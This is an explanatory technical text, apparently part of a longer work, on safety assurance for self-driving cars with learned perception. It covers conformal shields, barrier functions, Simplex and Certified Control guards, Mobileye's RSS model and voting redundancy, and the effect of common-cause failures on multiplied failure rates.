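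Miao and colleagues tested 54 combinations of road, weather and controller. The car was safe in all of them with perfect perception, but only in the nine with clear skies when it used its trained networks. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe, and those runs took 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception. In the remaining 12, the true state sometimes lay outside the set, so the proof did not apply. In separate tests, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time, but the proof requires 100%.

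The outcome also depended heavily on the steering controller. With the same networks and correction, one controller became safe in all 15 bad-weather cases, another in 12 and the third in only 6. One likely reason is that the controllers steer the car into different states, where the networks make different errors. An engineer who changes the controller would therefore have to test conformance again, even if the perception system stays the same.

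### Barrier functions with a known error limit

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, extend a method from control theory to uncertain measurements. A control barrier function h(x) is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The controller may let h fall, but ever more slowly as it approaches zero. A simple version of the rule is

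dh/dt ≥ −kh,

where k is a positive constant. Any motion that obeys the rule stays inside the region.

Suppose a robot has to stay at least 1 metre from a wall and is x metres away, so that h = x − 1. If it approaches at speed u, then dh/dt = −u, and the rule becomes u ≤ k(x − 1). With k = 1 per second and a measured distance of 3 metres, the robot may approach at up to 2 metres per second. If the measurement could be wrong by up to 0.5 metres, the robot has to allow for a true distance of 2.5 metres, and the limit falls to 1.5 metres per second. This applies the intersection rule to a continuous range of states and speeds.

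The general version subtracts a safety margin that grows with the possible error. The margin can also grow with the strength of the command, because uncertainty about the state may make the command's effect uncertain. Dean and colleagues prove that a controller that obeys this stricter rule keeps the machine in its safe region. They assume that engineers know the largest possible measurement error and how the machine moves, and that each measurement is enough to determine the state. A single image of a street does not meet the last condition, because it cannot show a child behind a parked van or how fast a car is moving.

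In a simulation by Dean and colleagues, a learning method that did not use a neural network was trained on 800 images to estimate the position and tilt of a two-wheeled Segway. With an assumed error limit of 0.2, their controller kept the Segway within its safe region, while one that ignored measurement error did not. The largest error in the successful run was 0.201, so the proof did not strictly cover that run. They also describe a practical version in which the software may relax the rule, at a high penalty, when no command satisfies it. The proof does not cover these cases either, in which the intersection is empty.

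The methods differ mainly in how much they assume about perception errors:

| Method | Assumption about perception | What the proof provides |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal shield | New images resemble the calibration images | The set contains the true state with a chosen average probability at each step |
| Shield with ranges of error rates | Each state's error rates lie within ranges estimated from data | A minimum probability of safety that shrinks with every step |
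| Correction with an inverse perception contract | The set always contains the true state | The machine stays in its safe region |
| Measurement-robust barrier function | Errors never exceed a known limit, and each measurement determines the state | The machine stays in its safe region |

The last two proofs have no time limit, but no finite number of tests can show that an error never happens. Keeping the summed risk for a 600-step trip down to 1% requires a miss rate of at most 1 in 60,000. By the 3/n rule, showing this with 95% confidence would take 180,000 independent trials without a miss. Miao and colleagues' sets missed the true state in 8.8% of tests, a rate that would produce about 53 misses in 600 steps.

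## A lidar check that does not ask what the object is

Engineers can leave a trained network as it is and add a second component, simple enough to analyse, that takes over when the network fails. This is an alternative to trying to show that the network never makes a certain error. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, pioneered this arrangement for control systems under the name Simplex.

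In a Simplex system, a capable but unverified controller normally runs the machine, and a simpler, verified one runs beside it. Engineers work out the recovery region, the set of states from which the simple controller can always keep the machine safe. If the machine reaches the edge of that region, the simple controller takes over. The simple controller is a guard, meaning a simpler, separately assured component that can block or override the main system's action. The Boeing 777 similarly has a secondary controller, based on the older 747's control laws, that keeps the aircraft within the limits of the earlier design.

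Simplex fails if both controllers depend on the same unverified perception. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) points out that standard Simplex designs leave the step that converts raw sensor data into controller inputs outside the verified part. If a car's object detector misses a stopped lorry, both controllers receive a description of an empty road. The simple controller can then calculate correctly and still drive into the lorry.

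### Finding obstacles from geometry

Sha's group therefore gave the guard its own perception. The group's *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022) analysed Depth Clustering, an existing lidar algorithm that uses geometry instead of a trained network. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) then built a guard around that algorithm.

A rotating lidar has a vertical stack of lasers. For each direction, the Depth Clustering algorithm takes the readings from the bottom up and calculates the slope from each point to the next. On a flat road the slope is close to 0°, and on the back of a lorry it is close to 90°. When the slope changes by more than a threshold, which Bansal and colleagues set at 10°, it marks that point and all the points above it as an obstacle.

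This rule is simple enough that one can prove it marks any upright obstacle on flat ground that two neighbouring beams hit, whatever the obstacle is. The line from the last road point to the first obstacle point has some slope α, and the line between the two obstacle points has a slope of 90°. The slope therefore changes by α at the first obstacle point and by 90° − α at the second. These changes add up to 90°, so at least one is 45° or more, which is far above the threshold.

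If only one beam hits the obstacle, α has to exceed 10° by itself. Far from the car, successive beams meet the road several metres apart. If a beam hits an object 30 centimetres above the road and 5 metres beyond the last road point, the slope is only about 3°, so the algorithm would treat the object as a gentle rise in the road.

Bansal and colleagues calculated the resulting limits for the 64-laser lidar in Waymo's public dataset. Within the sensor's 75-metre range, the minimum height for guaranteed detection stayed below half a metre for upright surfaces, surfaces leaning at 60°, and objects with a 27-centimetre gap beneath them, as under a car. The object must also be wide enough for a beam to hit it. The beams are 0.136° apart horizontally, or about 18 centimetres at 75 metres.

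A guaranteed detection distance D gives a maximum safe speed. Solving the earlier stopping-distance formula for speed gives

v = √(a²t² + 2aD) − at,

where a is the deceleration and t the reaction time. The group's simulated lidar was coarser, with 32 lasers spread over 41°. Although its range was 100 metres, the proof guaranteed detection of a car's rear, 75 centimetres high, only within about 21 metres. With braking of 7.5 m/s² and a reaction time of 0.01 seconds, the maximum safe speed was 17.7 metres a second, or 64 km/h. That reaction time is too optimistic. In the group's own measurements, the guard's computations alone took up to 0.048 seconds, and real brakes also need time to act. With the half-second used earlier, the limit falls to about 52 km/h.

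### What the guard needs to know

The guard does not need to classify obstacles, because a collision depends only on the space they occupy. If the obstacles cover areas O₁ to O_M, a path avoids them all by staying outside the union O₁ ∪ … ∪ O_M, which is the same whether the areas belong to pedestrians or rubbish bins. Detecting that something occupies a space without classifying it is called class-agnostic detection.

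For each obstacle, the guard uses the distance to its nearest edge and the stretch of road it blocks. If the guard underestimates the distance, the car brakes early, but overestimating it is dangerous, so the safety case needs a limit on how large an overestimate can be. The guard can ignore anything completely hidden behind a detected obstacle, since a car that avoids a wall also avoids the traffic behind it.

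In Perception Simplex, the main system is Apollo 5.0, Baidu's driving software. For each obstacle that Depth Clustering finds, the guard checks whether Apollo has also detected something there. If not, the guard uses the obstacle's position, speed and greatest possible acceleration to calculate everywhere it could go before the car can stop. If the car's planned path overlaps that area, the guard brakes.

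The guard corrects only missed detections. If Apollo detects a deer but drives into it anyway, the guard does not intervene, because it cannot determine whether avoiding the deer would cause a worse crash. The guard might therefore not have intervened in Tempe, where Uber's software had detected an object but predicted the wrong path for it.

### Tests of Perception Simplex

Bansal and colleagues tested the detection algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's dataset. These contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a collision risk and were not too close for the roof lidar to detect. An automatic comparison counted 7,402 of them as detected and the other 163 as possible misses. The researchers checked these 163 by hand and decided that none was a real miss. In 153 cases, they judged that the dataset's label was too large or out of place. The other ten were successive frames of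 one vehicle, which the algorithm had detected but split into two boxes.

This result is consistent with the proof but is weak evidence of a low miss rate. The researchers judged their own algorithm's errors, and many of the obstacles were probably the same vehicles in successive frames. If each scene counts as one independent trial, finding no misses in 16 scenes shows with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 17% of such scenes would contain a miss.

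They then simulated a car approaching a stationary vehicle from 10 to 100 metres away, at 5 to 40 m/s, and removed the vehicle from Apollo's detections. Below the 17.7 m/s limit, the guarded car had the same outcomes as one that braked from the first instant. Above it, the guarded car crashed more often, because the guard could not always detect the vehicle in time. The guard prevented some high-speed crashes only by luck, when false detections made the car brake early.

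The proof covers the step that separates obstacles from the road. It does not cover the later steps, in which the algorithm groups points and removes noise to reduce false alarms. If one of these steps removed a real obstacle, the guard would miss it even though the proved step had found it.

### Exchanging information with the main system

Perception Simplex has no lane information, so it can make a car stop for something parked beside its lane. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, May 2026) addresses this by letting the guard and the main system send information to each other.

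The main system sends the guard the lane positions. The guard still brakes for a missed obstacle in the car's own lane, but it only releases the throttle for one in the next lane and ignores those further away. The guard also sends the main system the location of the missed obstacle and requests a new plan. If the new plan is safe, the car follows it. Otherwise, the guard brakes.

Safety standards normally forbid a guard from using unverified information. Bansal and colleagues allow it if the information comes from a function that neither feeds into the obstacle detector nor depends on it. They prove that, under this condition, a failure of the obstacle detector alone is harmless. The guard may not use preprocessed images that feed into the detector, for example, because one fault in the preprocessing could disable both the detector and the guard.

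If lane detection and obstacle detection both fail, the exchange makes the guard less effective. Suppose the probability of a dangerous command is 0.2 from a lane error and 0.9 from a missed obstacle, and a lane error misleads the guard half the time. When both faults occur, the probability of a dangerous command is 0.92 without a guard, 0.2 with Perception Simplex and 0.56 with Synergistic Simplex.

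The tests of the first link used CARLA, a driving simulator, with ten runs for each combination of system and obstacle position. The main system failed to detect a parked obstacle in every run:

| System | Collisions, obstacle in lane | Routes completed, obstacle beside lane |
|---|---|---|
| Main system alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex, with lane information | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

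The researchers tested the second link separately, in the nuPlan simulator, because the network used in CARLA could not accept new constraints. The car completed its route in 29 of 39 runs by replanning around an obstacle in its lane. The two links have therefore not yet worked together in one car, even in simulation.

The CARLA tests ran in clear daylight without traffic, and the researchers assumed that lane detection was correct. They argue that a car needs correct lane detection anyway, just as it needs working brakes. But the same network produced both the lane and obstacle outputs from the same sensors, so low sun or a wet road could cause errors in both. Neither output feeds into the other, which satisfies the proof's condition but does not make their errors statistically independent.

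### Making the main system supply the evidence

Jackson and colleagues, at MIT and the Toyota Research Institute, doubted that a guard with its own simple perception could ever be good enough. They wanted a guard that was simple enough to verify, prevented collisions in a wide range of ordinary conditions, and did not intervene when the road was clear. These aims conflict in snow. A guard that brakes when at least 10% of lidar points are closer than the stopping distance can miss a motorcycle that accounts for fewer points. With a lower threshold, snowflakes trigger the brakes. An algorithm that distinguishes snow from motorcycles would help, but it would make the guard harder to verify.

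In Certified Control, the main system does this difficult work and must then submit evidence, called a certificate, to a small monitor. The certificate contains the proposed action, sensor readings that support it, and sometimes an interpretation of those readings. The sensor signs its readings cryptographically, so the main system can choose among them but cannot invent any. The monitor checks the certificate and blocks the action if the check fails.

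The lidar certificate is evidence that the lane is clear as far as the car's stopping distance. The main system removes points that it takes for snow and arranges the rest in horizontal rows. The monitor treats the lane ahead as a rectangle facing the car and checks that:

- every point is at least the stopping distance away;
- the points reach the left, right, top and bottom edges of the rectangle;
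- the gaps between neighbouring points are no larger than a set limit.

A reading from beyond the stopping distance shows that nothing solid blocked the beam before that distance. The certificate also limits the gaps between neighbouring points, so an obstacle wider and taller than the permitted gaps would have blocked at least one beam and produced a reading shorter than the stopping distance. If the limit is 20 centimetres in both directions, the certificate rules out a box 25 centimetres wide and high, but not a tall pole 10 centimetres thick.

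The monitor is 32 lines of code, and the researchers proved by hand that it performs these checks correctly. The software that filters out the snow and builds the certificate is more than 2,000 lines, including its libraries, but none of it has to be correct for the monitor's guarantee to hold. If the filter removes a real obstacle's points by mistake, it leaves a gap and the monitor rejects the certificate.

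The researchers tried this on a one-tenth-scale racecar with a real lidar. They dropped confetti in front of the car to imitate snow, and the monitor accepted certificates when the way ahead was clear. They then made the main software wrongly filter out plastic cables, standing in for fallen branches. Removing them left gaps, and the monitor rejected the certificates. Jackson and colleagues do not say how many trials they ran, so these tests show that the method can work but not how often it fails. The racecar software lacked the signatures, although separate timing tests suggested that signing and checking 100 points would take only 1.4 milliseconds.

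The lidar certificate assumes that the car knows where its lane is, as Synergistic Simplex does. Jackson and colleagues designed a second certificate to check that assumption. Its monitor tests whether the proposed lane lines are parallel, the right distance apart and visible in the camera image. A version that also uses lidar checks that the lines lie on the ground. In one test, the researchers raised a strip of tape on a platform so that it looked like a normal lane line to the camera, and the monitor rejected it. The ground check still relies on the main system to locate the ground correctly, so it removes only part of the dependence.

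Certified Control can also stop a car on a clear road if a software fault prevents the main system from producing a valid certificate. It suits only main systems that can supply the evidence for a certificate. An end-to-end network may issue a command without an explicit reason that a monitor could check.

### Trustworthy components and dependable systems

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, distinguish two ways to justify relying on a system with learned components. Under the trustworthiness perspective, engineers justify confidence in the learned component itself through careful training, analysis and testing. Under the dependability perspective, they trust that component as little as possible and rely on guards that they can understand almost completely. Bloomfield and Rushby favour the second but regard the two as ends of a spectrum.

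The second approach works well when a guard needs only simple information. For instance, a guard that keeps a drone inside a permitted area needs conventional navigation and the ability to turn the drone back. Sometimes designers can change the task to suit such a guard, for example by giving an autonomous shuttle bus its own track.

A car in ordinary traffic is harder to guard, because emergency braking for obstacles ahead covers only some of the hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which production systems gave some protection against rear-end collisions but none against side-on collisions at junctions. A lidar guard also cannot detect that a traffic rule applies, such as the duty to wait for a stopped school bus when the lane is clear. A guard that covers more hazards may need learned perception, and Bloomfield and Rushby discuss several ways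 to limit how much the safety case then relies on that perception.

Diversity means using perception systems with different designs and training data. If two systems each fail once in 10,000 demands and their failures are independent, both fail together once in 100 million. Bloomfield and Rushby call this calculation naive, because some scenes are difficult for every system. They prefer to combine the systems in one model of the surroundings, which predicts what the sensors should detect next and is corrected when the prediction is wrong. If a tracked car suddenly disappears, for example, the software can infer that an undetected vehicle is blocking the view of it. But if the software for every sensor fails to recognise white lorries against clouds, the model predicts no lorry, and the lack of detections appears to confirm the prediction.

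Defence in depth arranges guards in layers. In a nuclear power station, a limitation system corrects the normal controls before conditions become dangerous, and a separately assured shutdown system acts if that fails. In a car, a guard with learned perception could slow the car or change lanes early, and a simple emergency brake would act only if this was not enough. The learned guard need only be shown to keep emergency stops tolerably rare. The safety claim still rests on the emergency brake, so hazards that the brake cannot handle remain gaps in that claim.

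Explanations give a checker something to test. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, a system refuses a loan and states that it would have agreed if the applicant had earned $5,000 more. A simple program can reject the decision if that reason conflicts with the lender's policy, without knowing how the system reached the decision. Jackson and colleagues' certificate serves a similar purpose in a car, with the advantage that its evidence is physical measurements.

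Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest very narrow operating domains, or micro-ODDs, each with its own guard. In dense traffic, the guard might use radar and emergency braking. On a motorway, it might use a camera and conventional image processing to look further ahead, and respond by slowing the car. Each guard could be simpler and raise fewer false alarms than one designed for every road. However, another component has to recognise which domain the car is in, and if it selects the wrong guard, the assurance for the right one does not help. Bloomfield and Rushby think this recognition might be simple enough to assure, but this has yet to be shown.

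### Objects and conditions that defeat lidar

The proofs for Perception Simplex and Certified Control assume that solid objects return the laser light. Their rules imply different responses when this assumption fails:

| Situation | Perception Simplex | Lidar certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Low or thin object between the beams | Misses it | Accepts the path |
| Dark object that returns no light | Misses it | Rejects the path if the gap is large enough |
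| Clear glass that lets the beams through | Misses it | Accepts the path |
| Dense spray or steam | May brake for it | Rejects the path if it leaves a large gap |

Requiring evidence that the road is clear helps with dark objects, because a missing reading counts against the car's plan instead of disappearing from the data. But a beam can also fail to return because nothing is within range to reflect it. On a long, open road, the upper part of the rectangle may therefore lack readings even when the way is clear, and the monitor would stop the car unnecessarily.

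The height below which the check can miss an object depends heavily on the lidar. If the 32 lasers in the Perception Simplex simulation are evenly spaced, their beams are about half a metre apart vertically at 21 metres, and a person lying in the road could fit between two of them. Bansal and colleagues' proof therefore needs a rule on the minimum height of the objects a car must avoid, and it doesn't cover anything lower. A lidar with more closely spaced beams or a lower speed would extend the guarantee to smaller objects.

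Bad weather reduces the guard's range. As a rule of thumb, Bansal and colleagues estimate that haze shortens it tenfold and dense fog a hundredfold, so a range of 75 metres would fall to 7.5 metres in haze and 75 centimetres in dense fog. With a half-second reaction time and braking of 7.5 m/s², the maximum safe speed would be about 27 km/h in the haze and less than 5 km/h in the fog. The guard also needs another detector to identify when its range has changed.

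Spray and steam can hide a real obstacle or be mistaken for one. The racecar's snow filter works because a snowflake tends to produce a point with few neighbours. A dense plume of steam produces many points close together, so the same filter would probably keep them. Even if a better filter removed the plume, the beams the plume blocked would leave a gap in the certificate. The monitor would be right to reject that certificate, since there could be a person behind the steam, but the car might then stop at every steaming manhole.

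### Objects that have not yet entered the lane

The argument from the union of occupied areas works for stationary obstacles. But the car also has to avoid the areas that moving obstacles will occupy over the next few seconds, and those areas depend on what the obstacles can do. Bansal and colleagues' guarantees cover only obstacles that are stationary or moving away from the car. The lidar certificate covers only the lane's current state.

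At 50 km/h, the car in the earlier examples takes about 2.5 seconds to stop, and someone running at 4 metres a second can cover 10 metres in that time. If the guard allows for every object near the road to move that fast, the car will brake for lamp posts, but if it treats stationary objects as fixed, it won't protect a child who suddenly runs out. Measured speed helps once someone is moving, as Herzberg was in Tempe, but it can't distinguish a person waiting at the kerb from a lamp post.

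Bloomfield and Rushby mention a compromise in which the guard surrounds every object with a safety margin, whatever its type. Choosing the size of that margin raises the same problem, because a margin of 10 metres around every post and parked car would leave no usable road in a city, and a much smaller one would not be enough for a running child.

### Harmless objects in the lane

A guard that ignores categories also brakes for things the car could safely drive over. Jackson and colleagues note that a paper bag and a falling rock can leave the same gap in a lidar certificate. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a main system that correctly recognises a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it, but the emergency guard detects an obstruction and brakes hard. Such false alarms give developers a reason to weaken the guard, as they did at Uber.

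Using the classifier to choose which objects the guard ignores would reduce needless stops, but the car would hit some people whom the classifier mislabels. Suppose a car meets 1,000 empty bags for every person crouching in its lane. A guard that brakes for everything makes 1,000 needless stops for each person it protects. Suppose the guard instead ignores anything labelled a bag, and the classifier recognises 99% of bags but also labels 1% of crouching people as bags. The needless stops fall from 1,000 to 10, but the car drives into one in every 100 crouching people.

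The safety claim again depends on the classifier, as in the earlier example of the bag 25 metres ahead. By the 3/n rule, showing that this error affects fewer than 1 in 1,000 crouching people would take 3,000 independent trials without a mistake. Synergistic Simplex similarly depends on a trained network when it ignores an obstacle because of the obstacle's lane instead of its category, since the network supplies the lane.

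Engineers can avoid some of this dependence by using physical measurements. If the lidar shows that an object is lower than the car's underside, the car may be able to pass over it, whatever it is. This works for a flattened box but not for an upright bag as tall as a crouching child. A car that detects the bag early can slow gently or change lanes without identifying it. But if the next lane is occupied, the car has to stop for the bag or rely on the classifier's output that it is not a child.

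## Mobileye's redundancy argument: when failure rates can be multiplied

When a car relies on a trained network, its developers can add a second perception system and argue that the two will rarely be wrong at the same time. Mobileye, an Israeli company that supplies cameras and driving software to carmakers, bases much of its safety argument on this idea. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) divides the safety claim into planning and sensing. It offers a mathematical proof that the car never causes a crash if it plans with correct information about the road, and a statistical argument that the information from its sensing is almost never dangerously wrong.

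### Separating planning from sensing

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that human drivers cause one death per million hours of driving, and assume that the public will accept machines only if they are a thousand times safer. Directly testing for a rate of one death per billion hours would take at least a billion hours of driving, or about 30 billion miles, and the test would have to start again after any change to the planning software. Simulation does not avoid the problem, because a simulator that accurately predicts one planner's crash rate may still be wrong about the next, if the new planner makes an odd manoeuvre and the simulator does not model how human drivers react to it.

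Sensing is easier to test because there is a right answer. In its current account of its safety methodology, Mobileye points out that two people will agree on whether there is a car ahead, but may disagree about whether to give way to it. Engineers can also run a new detector on old recordings. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that the way a car drives affects what its sensors detect, but they consider the effect minor and think that engineers can correct for it by altering the recorded data. The lane-keeping tests by Miao and colleagues give some reason for doubt, since the same networks did much worse with some steering controllers than with others.

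### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The planning proof uses a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which turns the legal duty of care into mathematics. A car surrounded by traffic on a motorway cannot stop others from hitting it, so RSS aims only to ensure that it never causes a crash. It has five rules:

- Do not hit the car in front.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Do not insist on right of way when another road user fails to give it.
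- Take care where visibility is limited.
- Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

The first rule becomes a minimum distance. Suppose a car at speed v follows another at speed w. In the worst case, the front car brakes at its maximum rate B. The rear car accelerates at a during its response time ρ, and then brakes at a rate of at least b. To avoid a collision, the rear car needs a gap of

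d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/2b − w²/2B,

or zero if this is negative. The first three terms are the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last is the distance the front car covers.

If both cars are travelling at 90 km/h, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 7 and B = 8 metres per second squared, the required gap is 22 metres. If the front car can brake at 10 metres per second squared, the rear car needs 30 metres, so the proof no longer guarantees that 22 metres is safe. If the rear car had to assume that the front car could stop instantly, it would need 61 metres, and normal traffic would be impossible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values because they determine what a driver may assume about others.

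The proof works by induction. At the moment the gap becomes unsafe, the car still has just enough room to respond and brake, so it either regains a safe gap or stops. The same reasoning then applies to the next unsafe moment. With several cars nearby, the software calculates an acceleration limit for each one and applies the strictest. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) objected that Mobileye had not stated the rules in formal logic, so nobody could derive their consequences. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalised the model for motion along a lane and used a theorem prover to show that it prevents collisions.

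For pedestrians, RSS uses the same ideas with different values. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of someone standing in a residential street. If she accelerates at 2 metres per second squared during a half-second delay, then brakes at the same rate, she travels 50 centimetres before she stops, so the car must be able to stay outside a circle of that radius. A child who starts running at that acceleration and keeps going leaves the circle after 0.7 seconds. On some roads with a pavement, the car may assume that pedestrians will stay on it. If a pedestrian steps out too late for the car to stop, the car may hit her, but under RSS it is not responsible.

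These values make the planning proof depend on the classifier, because the software has to know whether an object is a pedestrian, a vehicle or a post to decide how it might move and who has priority. In Tempe, RSS would have required the car to brake for Herzberg even though she didn't have priority, because she entered the road at a safe distance. But the rule would have helped only if the software had given the planner her correct position and motion, and had not treated her as a static object.

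### Proofs that assume correct sensing

Advocates of provable safety see RSS as one layer of a larger guarantee. A car could have an operating-system core that engineers have proved free of certain faults, planning code that provably obeys RSS, and sensors with a known failure rate. Together these would limit the probability that the car causes a crash. The guarantee would be conditional, as most engineering calculations are, in the way that a braking-distance calculation assumes Newton's laws.

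Critics reply that most of the difficulty lies in the assumptions. Ice can make the car brake at less than the assumed rate b, the software can misread the layout of a junction, and pedestrians do not follow RSS. The sensor failure rate also differs from that of a brake part, which engineers can measure by testing thousands of identical parts under known loads. A network's failure rate depends on how often the car meets situations that nobody thought to include in the tests.

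A related dispute concerns a gate that lets a learned driving system act only when its command obeys RSS. Critics suspect that such a gate must either be so strict that the car can hardly drive or allow actions that nobody has proved safe. Supporters answer that the gate mainly has to limit speed and following distance, which simple code can check. They are right about following distance if lidar or radar measures it directly. But at a junction the gate also needs data on lanes, signs and right of way, which usually comes from the networks it is meant to restrain.

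The proof is still useful to a safety case because it rules out a large class of planning errors and shows what else needs evidence, but calling the whole car provably safe would be misleading. A safety case should list the proof's assumptions alongside it, with evidence for each. The guarantee becomes stronger as developers remove assumptions from the list.

### A vote among three subsystems

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider two sensing errors. In a safety-critical miss, the software classifies a dangerous situation as safe. A safety-critical ghost is the opposite error, and it may make the vehicle brake hard with traffic close behind. To reduce both, they propose three subsystems that use different technologies and vote on whether the situation is dangerous. The vote is wrong only if at least two subsystems are wrong in the same way.

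Suppose each subsystem misses a danger with probability at most p in an hour of driving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues do not assume that misses are fully independent. They assume that, for any two subsystems,

P(both miss) ≤ c × P(first misses) × P(second misses),

where c is a constant that equals 1 under independence. Three subsystems form three pairs, so the vote misses a danger with probability at most 3cp². The same bound applies to ghosts, and the total is 6cp².

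With c = 1 and p = 1 in 100,000, the total is 6 in 10 billion, which meets the target of 1 in a billion. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that developers who test each subsystem separately need on the order of 100,000 hours of recorded driving instead of a billion. By the 3/n rule, the figures would be 300,000 and 3 billion hours, which is still a ten-thousandfold reduction.

The reduction in testing depends on c. At this value of p, the design meets the target only if c is at most about 1.7. If c is 100, each subsystem may fail only about 1.3 times in a million hours for the design to meet the target. If the subsystems always fail together, c is 100,000 and voting provides no benefit. The recordings that establish p are far too few to establish c. To confirm directly that c is below 1.7, engineers would have to show that a given pair fails together less than once in 6 billion hours,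 which would take 18 billion hours without a joint failure. The argument avoids most of this testing by assuming that c is low enough, and the safety case has to support that assumption in some other way.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues support multiplying failure rates by pointing to physical differences between the sensors. Radar works in bad weather but can react to irrelevant metal objects, while cameras have the opposite weaknesses. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but they expect it to cause different errors, with the camera missing objects and the lidar reporting ghosts. This is only partly convincing, because dense fog also shortens a lidar's range so much that both sensors would miss a distant lorry.

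They add that a lidar in fog would classify high speeds as dangerous, so the car would slow down and could then brake safely. But under a two-out-of-three vote, the camera and radar can outvote the lidar. The car slows only if another subsystem also classifies high speeds as dangerous, or if the design lets each subsystem limit the speed on its own.

### Mobileye's two channels

Mobileye's more recent accounts describe two main perception channels. *True Redundancy* reports that the company has built one development car that drives on cameras alone and another on radar and lidar alone. Each channel produces a complete model of the surroundings, whereas many other designs merge the sensor data into a single model. The production car combines both channels, with the camera system as its backbone. Mobileye claims that each channel needs only tens of thousands of hours of validation data, compared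 with hundreds of millions for a merged system.

Mobileye justifies this by stating that the probability of missing a critical object is the product of the two channels' probabilities of missing it. With two channels, that is true only if the car responds when either one reports a danger. The rate of ghosts is then close to the sum of the two channels' rates. If each channel raises a dangerous false alarm once in 10,000 hours, the car brakes needlessly about once in 5,000 hours. If the car instead waits for both channels to agree, the probability of a ghost is the product of the two channels' probabilities, but the probability of a miss is close to their sum. A third channel avoids this choice, and a presentation for Mobileye's investors describes a vote among camera, radar and lidar to decide whether to brake strongly.

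Some outputs cannot be decided by majority vote. For example, three systems may each place the centre of the lane in a slightly different position. For such outputs, the presentation proposes a primary system, a guardian that checks whether the primary's answer is valid, and a fallback that supplies the answer if it is not. The result is then wrong only if at least two of the three err. For example, the guardian may accept a wrong answer from the primary, or reject a correct one when the fallback is wrong. As with voting, this reduces the error rate from about p to about p² only if the errors are independent.

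Mobileye counts an error as a perception failure only if it inevitably leads to a crash, so its failure rates are far lower than a detector's error rate per frame. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), which has Mobileye co-authors, links the two kinds of rate. Perception errors cause collisions only in critical situations, so the acceptable error rate is higher than the acceptable crash rate. Using driving data from German motorways, the paper calculates that the perception error rate has to be below 1 in 100,000 to keep collisions to one in a million hours.

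Mobileye has also relaxed its target. In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) ask for a failure rate no higher than that of human drivers, instead of one a thousand times lower. They consider this necessary but not sufficient, because human statistics include drunk and careless drivers, and they also require eliminating unreasonable risk. The less demanding target needs less data and allows more correlation between channels.

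### What one shared cause does to the product

For two channels that each fail once in 10,000 hours, the product that Bloomfield and Rushby call naive is one joint failure in 100 million hours. A common-cause failure, in which one condition makes both fail together, adds to this rate directly. If β is the share of each channel's failures that have a common cause, the joint rate per hour is about

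β/10,000 + ((1 − β)/10,000)².

| Share with a common cause (β) | Both channels fail | Equivalent c |
|---|---|---|
| None | Once in 100 million hours | 1 |
| 0.01% | Once in 50 million hours | 2 |
| 0.1% | Once in 9 million hours | 11 |
| 1% | Once in 990,000 hours | 101 |
| 10% | Once in 100,000 hours | 1,001 |

A shared cause in 1% of failures therefore makes the joint failure rate about 100 times worse. It also reduces the benefit of improving the channels. If both channels become twice as reliable but 1% of their failures still share a cause, the joint rate only halves, whereas it would fall to a quarter if the failures were independent.

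*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) proposes to meet a goal of one failure in 10 million hours by combining independent sensing systems that each fail once in 10,000 hours. Multiplying the failure rates of two such systems gives one joint failure in 100 million hours, a tenth of the rate the goal allows. That margin disappears if about 1 in 1,100 of each system's failures has a cause that makes both fail.

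The calculation also treats two failures in the same hour as simultaneous. If each failure lasts one second, two independent failures overlap only about once in 180 billion hours. A common cause makes both channels fail at the same moment, so the short duration of each failure doesn't make these joint failures rarer. Nearly all dangerous joint failures of two good channels would then come from common causes, which are left out when the two failure rates are multiplied.

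### Why independence is hard to show

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption on ordinary software in 1986. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification, and the researchers ran every version on a million test inputs. Most versions were very reliable, but two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, far more often than independence would predict, because different programmers had made mistakes on the same difficult cases.

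Strigini's *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs* describes the same problem for cars. A software design fault or a badly trained network causes failures with high probability in particular situations, which he calls failure regions, rather than at random as a worn part does. Engineers do not know where each subsystem's failure regions lie, how far they overlap, or how often a car enters the overlap. Strigini considers diverse sensors essential but thinks it is hard to determine how much they reduce the risk.

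Weather can make two channels fail together without any direct link between them. Suppose each channel fails only in heavy snow, which makes up 1% of driving time, and then fails once in 100 hours. Each channel's overall rate is still once in 10,000 hours. Even if the failures are independent during snow, both channels fail in the same hour once in 10,000 snowy hours, or once in a million hours overall. That is a hundred times the rate obtained by multiplying the two overall rates, the same increase as when 1% of failures have a common cause.

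Development can create shared failures too. If one team collects the training recordings for both channels on the same drives, neither network learns about objects that were absent from those drives. If the labellers overlook fallen scooters, both networks learn to treat them as background. Both may fail to recognise an overturned lorry because it is rare. The software that combines the channels is another shared point of failure. If it discards a real obstacle once in a million hours, the car will miss obstacles at least that often, however good the channels are.

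A shared map can have the same effect. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a car travelling at 30 metres a second towards a stopped vehicle 150 metres away. The car has to start braking at 3 metres per second squared if the vehicle is in its lane, but does not need to brake strongly if the vehicle is 5 metres to the side. An error of 5 metres is only 3% of the distance, but it can lead the car to take the wrong action. If both channels use one map to assign objects to lanes, an error in it can make both place the vehicle at the side of the road.

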